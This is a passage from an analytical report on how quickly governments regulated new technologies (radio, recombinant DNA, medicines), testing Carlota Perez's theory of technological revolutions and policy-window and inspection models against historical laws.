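The companies were much less willing to accept rules on their own transmissions. Anyone could still set up a station on any wavelength, and naval, commercial and amateur operators drowned out one another's signals. The Navy and other departments wanted the government to license stations. At House hearings in 1910, the National Electric Signaling Company answered, "All that we ask is to be let alone". It argued that rules drafted at a 1906 international conference in Berlin would have prevented important improvements. Amateurs feared that Congress would put them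 off the air.

Foreign pressure helped overcome this opposition. The Senate had never ratified the Berlin agreement, so late in 1911 the other members withdrew their invitation to the United States to attend the next conference, in London. The Senate ratified the agreement on April 3, 1912, and Congress then had to pass a domestic law to carry it out.

The *Titanic* sank twelve days later. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912* gives the common account that the disaster prompted the Radio Act of that August. Howeth disputes this because a Senate subcommittee had settled most of the disagreements and sent its bill forward before the ship sank, though he accepts that the disaster ensured the bill's passage. Howeth was a retired naval officer writing about a law the Navy had wanted, but the date of ratification supports his account.

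The sinking of the *Titanic* had a clearer effect on the rules for ships. The steamship *Californian* was less than 20 miles away, but its only radio operator had stopped listening after 16 hours on duty. In July 1912 Congress amended the 1910 law to require at least two radio operators and a backup power supply.

The Radio Act of August 13, 1912, required licences for stations and operators and gave distress calls absolute priority. It confined amateurs to frequencies above 1,500 kilocycles, which most professionals then considered of little use. White judges in *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)* that the United States was slow to regulate radio compared with most nations. Britain had required radio licences since 1904.

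Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 mainly for messages between ships and shore. Regular broadcasting to the public began in 1920, and stations multiplied. Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover tried to control them by assigning wavelengths, but courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the law gave him no power to refuse a license to a qualified applicant or add his own conditions. The Attorney General's office agreed in July 1926. The Federal Judicial Center describes the result as chaos, with widespread interference between commercial stations.

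Congress then quickly passed a bill based on proposals from a 1925 conference of officials and broadcasters, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. Coolidge signed it on February 23, 1927, less than eight months after the system broke down. Congress had also acted within months of the *Wabash* ruling on railroad rates.

The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission that could assign wavelengths, power and hours, and refuse licences. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927* reports that the commission had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, an average of more than eight per wavelength. Established broadcasters had good reason to accept a regulator, because without one a new station could ruin their signal.

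### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria could take in such DNA and copy it as they multiplied. Some biologists feared that bacteria able to live in the human gut might carry dangerous genes out of a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to suspend the riskiest experiments.

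About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the research could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set out four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments and prohibited others.

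The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines took only three years, partly because the agency did not need a new statute. It could make them a condition of its grants, which most university biologists depended on. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, lost federal grants after he gave patients abroad recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval. But the guidelines were not binding on companies that used their own money.

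Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, count the recombinant DNA guidelines among "formal governmental regulations" and argue that industry found them easier to follow because it had already adopted many of the practices. But hardly any industry existed when the guidelines appeared. Genentech, one of the first companies to work with recombinant DNA, was only two months old, so the argument fits university laboratories better.

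The first binding rules on recombinant DNA research came from authorities other than the NIH. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered everyone doing this research there, including scientists at Harvard and MIT. From 1978, Britain required laboratories to notify the government of such work. Congress considered several bills to extend the NIH guidelines to private companies, but passed none. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

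### Medicines

People sold medicines long before Congress existed, so the lag from first use to regulation means little. It is more useful to ask how much each law required and what happened before Congress required more.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed years of campaigning by the government chemist Harvey Wiley and a series of magazine articles about fraudulent remedies. The makers of patent medicines opposed it. The act banned the interstate sale of adulterated or misbranded drugs and required labels to disclose ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. A company could still sell a new drug without testing it if the label was accurate.

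In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. It did not test the product on animals. More than 100 people in 15 states died, according to *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?* (Philbrick, 2023). Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was legal at the time, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize this one only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

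Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. The law required a company to show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug. In 1933, reformers had introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law, but it was stuck in Congress for most of the next five years.

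The next major change followed thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Newspapers reported her story in July 1962, and President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

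Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. They also generally required researchers to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. Congress dropped Kefauver's proposals to limit patents.

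The requirement to prove that drugs worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The consent rule was more relevant, because the manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. The disaster gave Kefauver the votes for a bill he had written mainly for another purpose. Congress first required accurate labels, then evidence of safety 32 years later, and evidence that drugs worked 24 years after that.

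### What the quick cases have in common

The lag in the table is the calendar year of the first binding rule minus the calendar year of first use. Radio and broadcasting have separate rows because the 1912 law could not control broadcasting.

| Technology and jurisdiction | First use | First binding rule | Lag (years) | Trigger | Industry position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, United States | 1945, first bombs | 1946, state ownership and licences | 1 | The bombs themselves | Almost no private industry |
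| Aircraft, Britain | 1908, first flight | 1911, no-fly areas | 3 | Paris accident and coronation | Accepted a weakened bill |
| Aircraft, Connecticut | 1910, first documented flight | 1911, registration and licences | 1 | Arrival of airplanes | Very small |
| Aircraft, U.S. federal | 1903, first flight | 1926, licences and traffic rules | 23 | Air mail contracts and Mitchell's accusations | Mostly in favor |
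| Radio, U.S. federal | 1899, first commercial use | 1910, equipment on ships | 11 | *Republic* collision | Radio companies in favor |
| Broadcasting, U.S. federal | 1920, regular service | 1927, control of wavelengths | 7 | Court rulings and interference | Established stations mostly in favor |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1973, first gene transfer into bacteria | 1977, Cambridge ordinance | 4 | Scientists' warnings | Scientists divided |
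| Medicines, U.S. federal | No useful date | 1906, labels and purity | – | Reports of fraud and adulteration | Patent-medicine makers opposed |

Regulation seems to come sooner when a public authority already controls something that a technology's users need. The federal government owned the nuclear plants, the NIH paid for most of the biology research, and British railway and electricity companies needed Parliament's permission to build. Philbrick suggests that the technologies regulated quickly tend to be ones the government effectively built itself. The internet is a counterexample. It grew out of government research, but private companies were running it by the 1990s, and Congress chose light rules. Kulothungan and colleagues cite a 1996 law that protected online platforms from liability. Whether the government owns a technology when the law is written may therefore matter more than whether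 it paid for the invention.

Firms also tend to accept rules that give them something they cannot get on their own. Shipboard radio requirements brought radio companies customers, airlines got beacons, and broadcasters got protection from interference. But industry support does not guarantee speed. Samuel Insull waited 15 years for Illinois to regulate electricity prices, and federal aviation law came 23 years after the first flight even though many in the industry wanted it.

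Whether a disaster occurred does not reliably distinguish technologies that were regulated quickly from those that were regulated slowly. Congress strengthened drug law within a year of the sulfanilamide deaths, but reformers had already waited four years for their bill to pass, and the original law was more than three decades old. Recombinant DNA came under rules before it had caused any known injury.

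These patterns are weak evidence for a general rule because most of the cases were chosen because regulation came quickly. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. Even if every quick case had a cooperative industry, that would reveal little without checking how many slow cases had one too. Insull's campaign shows why that check matters.

The number of cases is also very small. If a feature led to quick regulation only 37 percent of the time, three randomly chosen technologies with that feature would still all be regulated quickly about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These cases were not chosen at random, so they are even weaker evidence than that calculation suggests. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and the table has only eight rows.

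Whether a technology counts as quickly regulated can depend on the starting point. Federal rules for American aviation came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, 12 years after the first scheduled airline service in 1914, and about three months after the first contract air mail flights in February 1926.

One quick case disproves the claim that regulation always takes decades. Estimating how often regulation comes quickly would require a list of technologies chosen before anyone looked at the dates, with each lag measured from the same kind of starting point to the same kind of legal event. The list would also have to include technologies that legislatures never regulated. Omitting them because they have no lag to record would make governments look faster than they were.

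## Do theories of technological revolutions explain the timing?

Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions accounts fairly well for some American laws of the 1930s, but it cannot explain when railways, electricity and cars first came under binding rules. Perez, an economist of innovation, argues that investors lead the first decades of a technological revolution with little interference from government. She says a financial crash follows, and the state then returns to control finance, spread the gains and redirect business. If these stages set the timing of regulation, few important laws would come before the crash, but Britain's first national laws for railways and electricity both came before it.

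### From long waves to great surges

Economists usually trace the idea of long waves to Nikolai Kondratieff, who worked in Moscow in the 1920s. Bernard, Gevorkyan and colleagues report in *Time Scales and Mechanisms of Economic Cycles* that Kondratieff studied prices, interest rates and the output of goods such as coal and pig iron in four countries from 1790 to 1920. He removed the long-term trend, then took nine-year averages to smooth out shorter cycles. The smoothed data seemed to rise and fall in waves of 48 to 60 years.

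His data covered only about two and a half such waves, which the economist George Garvy objected in 1943 was not enough evidence of a regular cycle. The averaging could also have created false waves. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at the same Moscow institute, showed in 1927 that averaging purely random numbers can produce smooth waves.

In *Business Cycles* (1939), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that the waves occur because innovations come in bunches. Entrepreneurs borrow to exploit them, high profits attract imitators, and growth slows once the economy has absorbed the change. He thought markets would normally recover by themselves, so governments had almost no part in his explanation.

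Perez started from this tradition, working with the British economist Christopher Freeman, but came to doubt its dates. In *From long waves to great surges*, Perez (2015) recalls that the 1920s troubled her most. The usual dates put the decade in a downswing, although the United States was booming and most of the technologies behind the later post-war boom were already spreading. She therefore stopped dating the waves by economic growth and instead dated them by how far each set of technologies had spread. This puts the 1920s in the middle of the spread of the car and mass production. She calls each such process a great surge, and reports that surges have lasted from less than 40 years to more than 60.

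Perez also breaks with Schumpeter over the state. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she called its role in bringing about good times his "blind spot" and said her own view was closer to Karl Polanyi's. Polanyi, an economic historian, argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the spread of markets in the nineteenth century did so much damage that people turned to the law for protection, for example through limits on factory work. He called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement".

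Perez agrees with Polanyi that politics is part of how capitalism develops rather than an outside disturbance, but she differs from him on timing. Polanyi described markets and protective laws as advancing together for most of a century, while Perez expects most of the response to come after a crash. The British railway laws of the 1840s fit Polanyi's version better.

### The five revolutions

*Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) defines a technological revolution as a group of connected technologies that can also transform the rest of the economy. It usually includes a cheap input with many uses, new industries that depend on that input, and new infrastructure. In the second revolution these were coal, steam engines and railways. Each revolution also changes what managers consider common sense about how to organize a business. Ford's assembly line, for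 example, influenced companies outside the car industry.

Perez dates the start of each surge from a "big bang", an innovation impressive enough to convince investors that large profits are possible. The table gives her dates, and the lengths are the differences between consecutive dates.

| Revolution | Big bang | Turning point | Years from big bang to turning point | Length of turning point in years | Years to next big bang |
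|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill | 1793–97 | 22 | 4 | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829, test of the *Rocket* locomotive | 1848–50 | 19 | 2 | 46 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant | 1890–95 | 15 | 5 | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, Ford's Model T | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | 21 | 4 or 14 | 63 |
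| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | 2000 onward | 29 | Unfinished | – |

Britain led the first two revolutions. The United States and Germany overtook it in the third, and the United States led the last two. Perez places the early electrical networks for lighting and factories in the third surge and the supply of electricity to every home in the fourth.

### Why the state steps back and then returns

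In the first stage, the installation period, nobody yet knows which products will sell or which companies will survive, so the economy needs investors who will back many experiments and accept that most will fail. Perez told Lebdioui that "relatively unfettered finance is indispensable" at this point. A bank that judged borrowers by their past profits would rarely lend to a company with a new kind of product.

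In the same interview she said that even in these years the state should make experiments easier and protect people who lose their jobs or see their region decline. She criticized the governments of the 1980s for giving finance a free hand and neglecting those people. Her claim that the state stands back early therefore partly describes what governments have done and is only partly advice.

The experiments end in a bubble. Perez (2017), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, explains that the new industries are too small to absorb all the money investors want to put into them. Share prices rise far above what the businesses' earnings can justify, and then collapse. Many shareholders lose their savings, but the canals or railways remain for other companies to use.

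The turning point follows the crash and is a period of recession or uneven growth. Inequality has usually widened by then, and people who have lost their livelihoods often support populist leaders. Governments respond by regulating finance, reducing inequality and trying to restart growth.

Perez thinks markets cannot manage this recovery alone because many investments pay off only if others are made too. A family will not buy a house outside the city without a road, an electricity supply and a mortgage, and a carmaker cannot provide all of those. After the Second World War, governments tilted the playing field, in Perez's phrase, by helping to build suburbs, supporting home ownership, and using the welfare state to keep household incomes steadier so that people could go on buying goods.

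If the policies work, the deployment period begins. Companies that make things, rather than financiers, lead the economy, and the technology raises living standards more widely for two decades or so. Growth slows when markets fill up, and investors start looking for the next revolution.

While researching a book on these periods of prosperity, Perez identified three areas in which the leading countries had made major changes each time. She described them to Lebdioui:

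- Governments gave innovation a direction. They wrote policies and regulations that favored it, and secured the revenue and competent officials to carry them out.
- They dealt with powerful interests, by regulating monopolies and making finance serve production again. This also required a stable international situation and some agreement among the national elites.
- They promoted the common good through welfare, education, health, infrastructure and similar spending, which reversed the earlier growth of inequality.

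Laws on railroad rates and electricity monopolies clearly belong to the second area. Safety regulation is harder to place because Perez does not mention boilers, brakes or wiring, though they arguably come under health.

### The laws in Perez's periods

The table places fourteen of the main laws in Perez's periods. Deployment runs from the end of one turning point to the next big bang. For the fourth turning point, the table uses her separate dates for Europe and the United States.

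| Law | Surge and period | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain 1840, railway inspection | Second, installation | No |
| Britain 1844, railway fares and purchase | Second, installation | No |
| Britain 1882, electricity supply | Third, installation | No |
| New York 1884, burying electric wires | Third, installation | No |
| United States 1887, railroad rates | Third, installation | No |
| Britain 1889, train brakes and signalling | Third, installation | No |
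| United States 1893, train brakes and couplers | Third, turning point | By date only |
| Britain 1903, number plates and driving licences | Third, deployment | By date only |
| United States 1906, maximum railroad rates | Third, deployment | Yes |
| Wisconsin and New York 1907, electricity commissions | Third, deployment | Yes |
| Britain 1930, road traffic | Fourth, turning point | By date only |
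| United States 1935, trucks and buses | Fourth, turning point | Yes |
| United States 1935, electricity holding companies | Fourth, turning point | Yes |
| United States 1966, car safety | Fourth, late deployment | Doubtful |

Six of the fourteen laws (43 percent) fall in installation periods, which cover 55 of the 142 years from 1829 to 1971 (39 percent). Legislatures therefore passed these laws about as often during installation as at other times, with no sign that they were waiting for a crash.

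The turning points match the timing of the laws somewhat better. Because they are short, we would expect fewer than two of the fourteen laws to fall in them by chance, but four did. However, Congress passed two of those four in August 1935, and a different choice of laws could easily change the count. This is at most weak evidence that crashes make legislation more likely.

The Public Utility Act of 1935 fits Perez's account best. Three years after Insull's collapse, Congress made finance serve production by ordering regulators to break up the most elaborate holding companies. Even in this case, the crash was only part of the cause, because the Senate had ordered its inquiry into the holding companies in 1928, when share prices were still rising.

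Some of the other laws match the theory only by date. President Harrison and the railroad unions were already asking for safer train brakes and couplers in 1889, before the turning point of the 1890s began. In Britain, a royal commission recommended new traffic rules in the summer of 1929, a few months before the Wall Street crash. The Motor Car Act of 1903 appears under deployment only because it came late in the steel and electricity surge. The surge that includes the car began five years later.

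The British laws of 1844 and 1882 fit Perez's theory least well. Gladstone's railway Act dealt with monopoly and cheap travel for the poor, both of which she lists among the things states do after a crash, but Parliament passed it just before the worst of the railway mania. The Electric Lighting Act became law while the shares of electrical companies were collapsing, but Parliament was responding to many requests to dig up streets. Companies in both industries needed permission from public authorities before they could build, which explains the early dates more simply than any stage of a surge does.

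The American car safety law of 1966 poses the opposite problem, because it came 23 years after the end of the turning point and only five years before Intel's microprocessor. The date does not contradict Perez outright, since she expects an active state during deployment. But she expects the state to act to open up markets for the new technology, and by 1966 most American families already had a car. Injury research and the General Motors scandal explain the date much better.

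The 1960s might still fit her scheme. In the strategy+business roundtable *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, Perez described the decade as a time of maturity, when relatively affluent people were in a position to complain about excess consumption. One could extend this to safety, since people who already own a car may start to ask for a safer one. That would be a reasonable hypothesis about late regulation, but it explains the timing by prosperity rather than a crash.

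### Rules for one technology or for a whole economy

Perez offers a possible explanation for these exceptions. She distinguishes a technology system, such as television and the industries around it, from a whole technological revolution. She writes that each new system will probably need its own rules, training and other institutions. The deep reform that follows a crash concerns the institutions of the whole economy. On this reading, a railway inspector in 1840 is not evidence against her theory, because a new industry can get new rules at any time.

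She made this distinction in general terms in 2009, so it was not devised to explain away these particular laws. It also makes sense, because a country can require safe boilers long before it decides how to tax wealth, insure the unemployed or supervise banks. The New Deal was a much larger change than any single law in the table, and it did follow a crash.

With this defence, the theory no longer explains timing, because if rules for one technology can come at any stage, the theory can't be used to predict whether a country will regulate cars in 1903 or 1966. A reader who wants to know when a legislature will act on a new technology would have to consider other factors, such as who can block the law and whether companies need a public permit.

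The distinction also leaves some cases that do not fit. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the largest businesses in the country. This was as much a reform of economic power as a rule for one industry, and it came three years before Perez's turning point. Her own example of European welfare policy also starts too early. In the strategy+business roundtable, she noted that most European countries later followed the example Bismarck set in Germany in the 1880s, but that decade falls in the installation period of the third surge.

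A similar problem arises at the other end of a surge. Between 1966 and 1972, besides regulating car design, the United States passed a strong clean air law and set up federal agencies for workplace safety and consumer products. The clean air, workplace and consumer product laws applied to thousands of companies in many industries, so they can hardly count as rules for a single technology. They came in the last years of deployment and the first of a new installation period, when Perez's sequence gives least reason to expect them.

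A better defence might be that laws passed during installation tend to be weak. The courts stripped the 1887 Act of most of its force within ten years, and Congress restored it in 1906, during deployment. Parliament never used its power under the 1844 Act to buy railways or cut their charges. American steamboat laws followed the same pattern. Congress passed an ineffective law in 1838 and an effective one in 1852, two years after the turning point of the second surge.

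This version is more interesting than the original, but it also has exceptions. The British brake law of 1889 gave officials real power over equipment during an installation period. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 was, if anything, too strong, since investors blamed it for keeping them out of the industry. Perez does not make this argument herself. Testing it would require defining a weak law in advance, then checking the argument against cases other than those that suggested it.

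Perez also writes that public institutions have typically lagged 20 to 30 years behind firms. She means that ministries were slow to adopt the new ways of organizing work, because they face no competitors that could put them out of business. This is not a prediction about regulation, since a government can pass a modern law while still running its offices in an old-fashioned way. Britain, for example, had railway inspectors 11 years after the *Rocket* trials.

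### Is there a regular cycle at all?

The main statistical objection is to the long waves Perez started from. A statistician can treat any series of figures as a mixture of waves of different lengths and measure the strength of each. A real 50-year cycle would make waves of about that length noticeably stronger than the others.

Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, looked for such peaks in long records of the concentration of sea power since the 1490s and of deaths in wars between great powers. He found no distinct cycle in either, and reports that figures for economic output also lack one. Instead, longer waves were stronger than shorter ones. In the sea-power series, their strength grew roughly as the length to the power of 1.8, so doubling the length made a wave about three and a half times as strong.

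A researcher with *T* years of data cannot identify a wave much longer than *T*/2, because the record has to contain the wave at least twice. If longer waves are always stronger, the strongest wave the researcher can find will be about *T*/2 long. Economists in the twentieth century had 100 to 150 years of statistics, so *T*/2 was 50 to 75 years. Their long waves of 50 to 60 years may therefore reflect the length of the record more than anything in the economy.

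The objection is serious for Kondratieff but less so for Perez, who does not claim that surges have a fixed length and measures how technology spreads instead of measuring output. She accepts that economists can test long waves with statistics, but describes great surges as a historical narrative that needs other evidence. Silverberg's own conclusion is compatible with something like her surges, because he thinks that innovations cluster at irregular intervals and that technologies can still have long periods of rise and decline.

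Perez's surges do not come at regular intervals, though. The completed ones lasted from 33 to 63 years, measured from one big bang to the next. Perez acknowledges that "the dating is inevitably fuzzy" and says that the regularity is in the type of process. That is a fair answer to a critic who demands a 50-year cycle, but the theory still cannot predict whether a reform will come in five years or 25.

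Some of her dates also shift with the context. In her interview with Lebdioui, she dated the Belle Époque, the golden age of the third surge, from 1871 to 1914. Those dates would start the golden age four years before the steel plant that started the surge, and would include the installation period and the recession. Her turning point for the railway surge starts in 1848, although railway shares began to fall in 1845 and Britain had a financial crisis in 1847.

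### Four completed cases and one unfinished one

Only four surges have run their course, which is very few for a general theory. They are not independent either, since Britain or the United States was at the center of each one and later reformers knew about earlier reforms. The third is also a weak example of a mid-surge crash because, by Perez's own account, it had several collapses, mostly in countries outside the core.

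Much of the theory's appeal therefore comes from the fourth surge, which included the crash of 1929, the New Deal and the prosperity after the Second World War. These events match the theory's stages closely, but the war makes them hard to interpret. strategy+business quotes Perez as saying that business leaders discovered the advantages of working with government only through the experience of the war. If she is right, a golden age may need more than a crash and a reforming president.

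Perez and Freeman respond to the small number of cases by relying on what Freeman called reasoned history. They compare many kinds of evidence within each surge, such as the price of the main input, the frequency of strikes, unusual profits and changes in regulation. This can make a causal story more convincing than a single data series would, but the story still rests on only four cases.

The fifth surge is a better test because Perez described the stages before it had finished. In June 2004, in a preface to *Revoluciones tecnológicas y capital financiero*, the Spanish edition of her 2002 book, she wrote that the internet bubble had served its purpose and it was time to give the new technology a social direction. A second and larger crash followed in 2008, and she then extended the turning point to include it.

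The golden age had still not begun when the newsletter Stratechery quoted Carlota Perez comparing the present with the 1930s. In 2025 she told Lebdioui that the world was still at the turning point, and that this one had lasted longer than any before it. Counted from 2000, it had lasted 25 years, compared with 14 for the longest earlier one.

She has given several reasons for the delay. Governments rescued the financial system after both crashes without reforming it enough, leaders live longer and hand over power later, and global companies depend less on the prosperity of their home countries. Each is plausible, but she offered them after the delay had become obvious, and they would explain a delay of ten years as well as one of thirty. Silverberg had warned in 2005 against finding a separate excuse for every wave that fails to take its expected form.

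Economists who share much of Perez's approach disagree about which surge the world is in. *As Time Went By* (Louçã, 2019) places the present in the fourth wave's long decline, which began in 1973–75. Francisco Louçã co-wrote a history of the five technological revolutions with Freeman, and he too thinks institutions have failed to adapt to technologies that have existed for decades.

Perez and Louçã accept much of the same theory but place the same fifty years at different stages, so they differ on what should come next. Perez hopes for reforms that open a golden age halfway through the information revolution, of which she considers artificial intelligence the latest part. Louçã writes that long declines have ended in different and unpredictable ways, including world war and inflation.

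Freeman expected some of these difficulties. In his foreword to Perez's book, he wrote that the theory was not meant to be a straitjacket for real events. He also thought the need for new regulation would already become clear during the financial frenzy, at least in the leading countries. If he was right, a law passed shortly before a crash is less surprising, but the boundary between the stages is even less useful for dating laws.

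### What the theory can and cannot predict

One way to judge the theory is to imagine using it to make forecasts at the start of each surge. Perez says installation lasts 20 to 30 years or more and the turning point lasts two to 13 years or more. These ranges produce definite forecasts if we ignore the words "or more", which would make any date acceptable.

| Start of surge | Forecast start of turning point | Perez's date | Latest forecast end | Perez's end date |
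|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 | 1849–59 | 1848 | 1861 | 1850 |
| 1875 | 1895–1905 | 1890 | 1903 | 1895 |
| 1908 | 1928–38 | 1929 | 1942 | 1933 in Europe, 1943 in the United States |
| 1971 | 1991–2001 | 2000 | 2013 | None by 2025 |

The latest end date is 13 years after the turning point actually began. The forecasts for the crash are right twice, one year out once and five years out once. Perez worked out her ranges from these same surges, so we should expect them to fit. Only her forecast for the end of the fifth turning point reaches well beyond the evidence she had in 2002, and it has failed.

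The theory is more useful for predicting the kind of politics that follows a crash. Perez expects a bubble in a widely used technology to be followed by anger about inequality, pressure to control finance and demands for action against the largest companies. The 1930s match this well. A government that wanted to reform an industry would be sensible to have a bill ready for such a moment, as Congress did in 1935 thanks to the Senate's investigation of the holding companies.

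Perez does not think that technology determines whether the government succeeds. She told Lebdioui that a better future was technically possible and that only politics could make it probable. So when she writes that a golden age requires reform, she is describing a condition for prosperity that can go unmet for a long time.

Her stages are even less useful for predicting individual laws. They could not have been used in 1835 to predict that railway inspectors would arrive within five years, or in 1910 to predict that carmakers would be free to design their cars almost as they liked until the 1960s. They also cannot be used to predict whether the first rules will cover safety or prices. During the same surge, Britain regulated both at once for electricity, while New York regulated its wires 23 years before it gave a state commission power over electricity prices.

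Six of the fourteen laws in the table came during installation, so Perez's stages are not a good reason to expect no regulation of a new technology before a crash. Nor is a law premature just because it came during installation. Some of the six did harm or had little effect, but the Act of 1840 gave British passengers inspected railway lines eight years before Perez's next turning point.

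## What political conditions made regulation possible?

Perez's stages are a poor guide to when individual laws passed, partly because they leave out who wanted a law, who opposed it and what had just happened. Some other scholars emphasize disasters and the proposals reformers had ready beforehand, while others point to courts' failure to control large companies. A third group focuses on the regulated industry, which may ask for rules or grow strong enough to block them.

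### Disasters and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transportation policy to find out why Congress suddenly took up some issues and ignored others. According to Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that flow largely independently:

- The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to fix.
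- The policy stream contains the solutions that officials, academics and interest groups have already worked out.
- The politics stream covers how willing people in power are to act, which can change with an election or a shift in public mood.

A new law becomes possible when someone connects a recognized problem, a proposed solution and favorable politics during a brief policy window. Kingdon called the people who try to do this policy entrepreneurs. They often start with a favorite solution and then look for a problem to attach it to.

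A focusing event can open a window for regulation by drawing attention to a problem, but passing a law also takes a workable proposal and political support. Birkland defines such an event as rare, harmful, tied to a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at the same time. Public alarm usually fades faster than anyone can write a good law. After a boiler explosion, someone has to decide how inspectors will test boilers, who will pay them and what happens to an owner who refuses inspection. If nobody has already done this work, or nobody in power will sponsor the bill, the window will probably close before a law passes. Opponents know this, so they try to slow the debate until people start to think about costs.

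On this theory, a law should follow within months of a disaster if a bill and a sponsor already exist, and will usually not follow otherwise. The sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 fit this best, because reformers had introduced a drug bill four years earlier and Congress passed one within a year of the deaths. The brake law that followed the Armagh collision also came from a minister who had already promised a bill. The *Sultana* explosion killed many more people than either, but Congress took almost six years to respond. It happened in April 1865, the month of Lincoln's assassination and the surrender of the main Confederate army, so politicians were occupied with other matters.

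Disasters attract attention far more reliably than they produce laws. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. In a later paper, Birkland stressed that an event does not guarantee policy change. It can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but Kingdon thought it needed an "accompaniment", such as an existing worry or another recent disaster of the same kind.

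Solutions often exist before the disaster that prompts their adoption, so the resulting law may have little to do with the disaster's cause. After the September 11, 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, much of which conservatives had wanted for years. It did not create a commission to investigate the attacks until more than a year later. The 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work, which followed the thalidomide disaster, is another example.

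The legislature's powers also limit which solutions can pass. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for schools. Birkland reports that the federal laws that followed mostly made punishments harsher and funded school security and violence prevention. The Constitution made it hard for Congress to restrict violent entertainment, and Congress did not run the schools.

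The way a technology kills people also affects how soon it is regulated. A plane crash that kills 200 people is a focusing event in a way that 200 fatal car crashes on different roads are not, even though the car crashes kill at least as many. This helps explain why Congress waited so long to regulate car design and train couplers.

Visible damage also helps regulation pass. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 covered birds and beaches in Alaska with oil, and Birkland credits the public outrage with ending a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did no visible damage, so supporters of nuclear power could present it as a success because the backup systems had prevented something worse. By then the government had replaced the agency that promoted nuclear power with one that only regulated it.

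This theory's main weakness is that it is hard to prove wrong. Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until afterward, and a historian can nearly always find an old proposal that resembles the law that passed. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 fits the theory worst. No electrical disaster prompted it, and Parliament passed it because companies were asking to dig up the streets. Kingdon allowed for windows that open without a disaster, for example when accident statistics get worse. But the more kinds of event can open a window, the less useful the theory is for predicting when one will open.

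### Why inspectors replaced courts

People injured by a company could sue it long before there were any inspectors. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that after the Civil War, these lawsuits no longer worked well in the United States because companies had become rich enough to subvert the courts. Subversion here includes bribery and threats, but also legal tactics such as hiring better lawyers and delaying a trial.

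Plenty of evidence shows that victims did badly. The family of a worker killed in an industrial accident received about eight months' pay on average, and in about 40 percent of cases it received nothing. In 1866 a New York court held that a railroad that started a fire had to pay only for the house next to it, however many others burned down. But these results do not prove that companies subverted the courts. The New York judges may have believed their stated reason, that no company could afford to pay for every house.

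Glaeser and Shleifer built a mathematical model to show why inspection might work when lawsuits fail. The following example uses their formulas with invented figures.

Suppose a railroad can fit better brakes for $100 per train. The brakes reduce its chance of a serious accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. An accident does $4,000 of harm for every train the company runs, so a bigger company has bigger accidents. The brakes prevent an average of $200 of harm per train (5 percent of $4,000), so they are worth buying. The company will buy them only if the law makes it more expensive not to. The penalty this requires depends on the type of law:

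- **Strict liability:** The company pays after any accident, even if it had good brakes. The brakes reduce its chance of paying by only 5 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least $100 ÷ 0.05 = $2,000 per train.
- **Negligence:** The company pays only if it has an accident and did not have the brakes. Buying them removes a 10 percent chance of paying, so the penalty must be at least $100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000 per train.
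- **Inspection:** The company pays if an inspector finds that the brakes are missing, whether or not there has been an accident. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the penalty must be at least $100 ÷ 0.5 = $200 per train.

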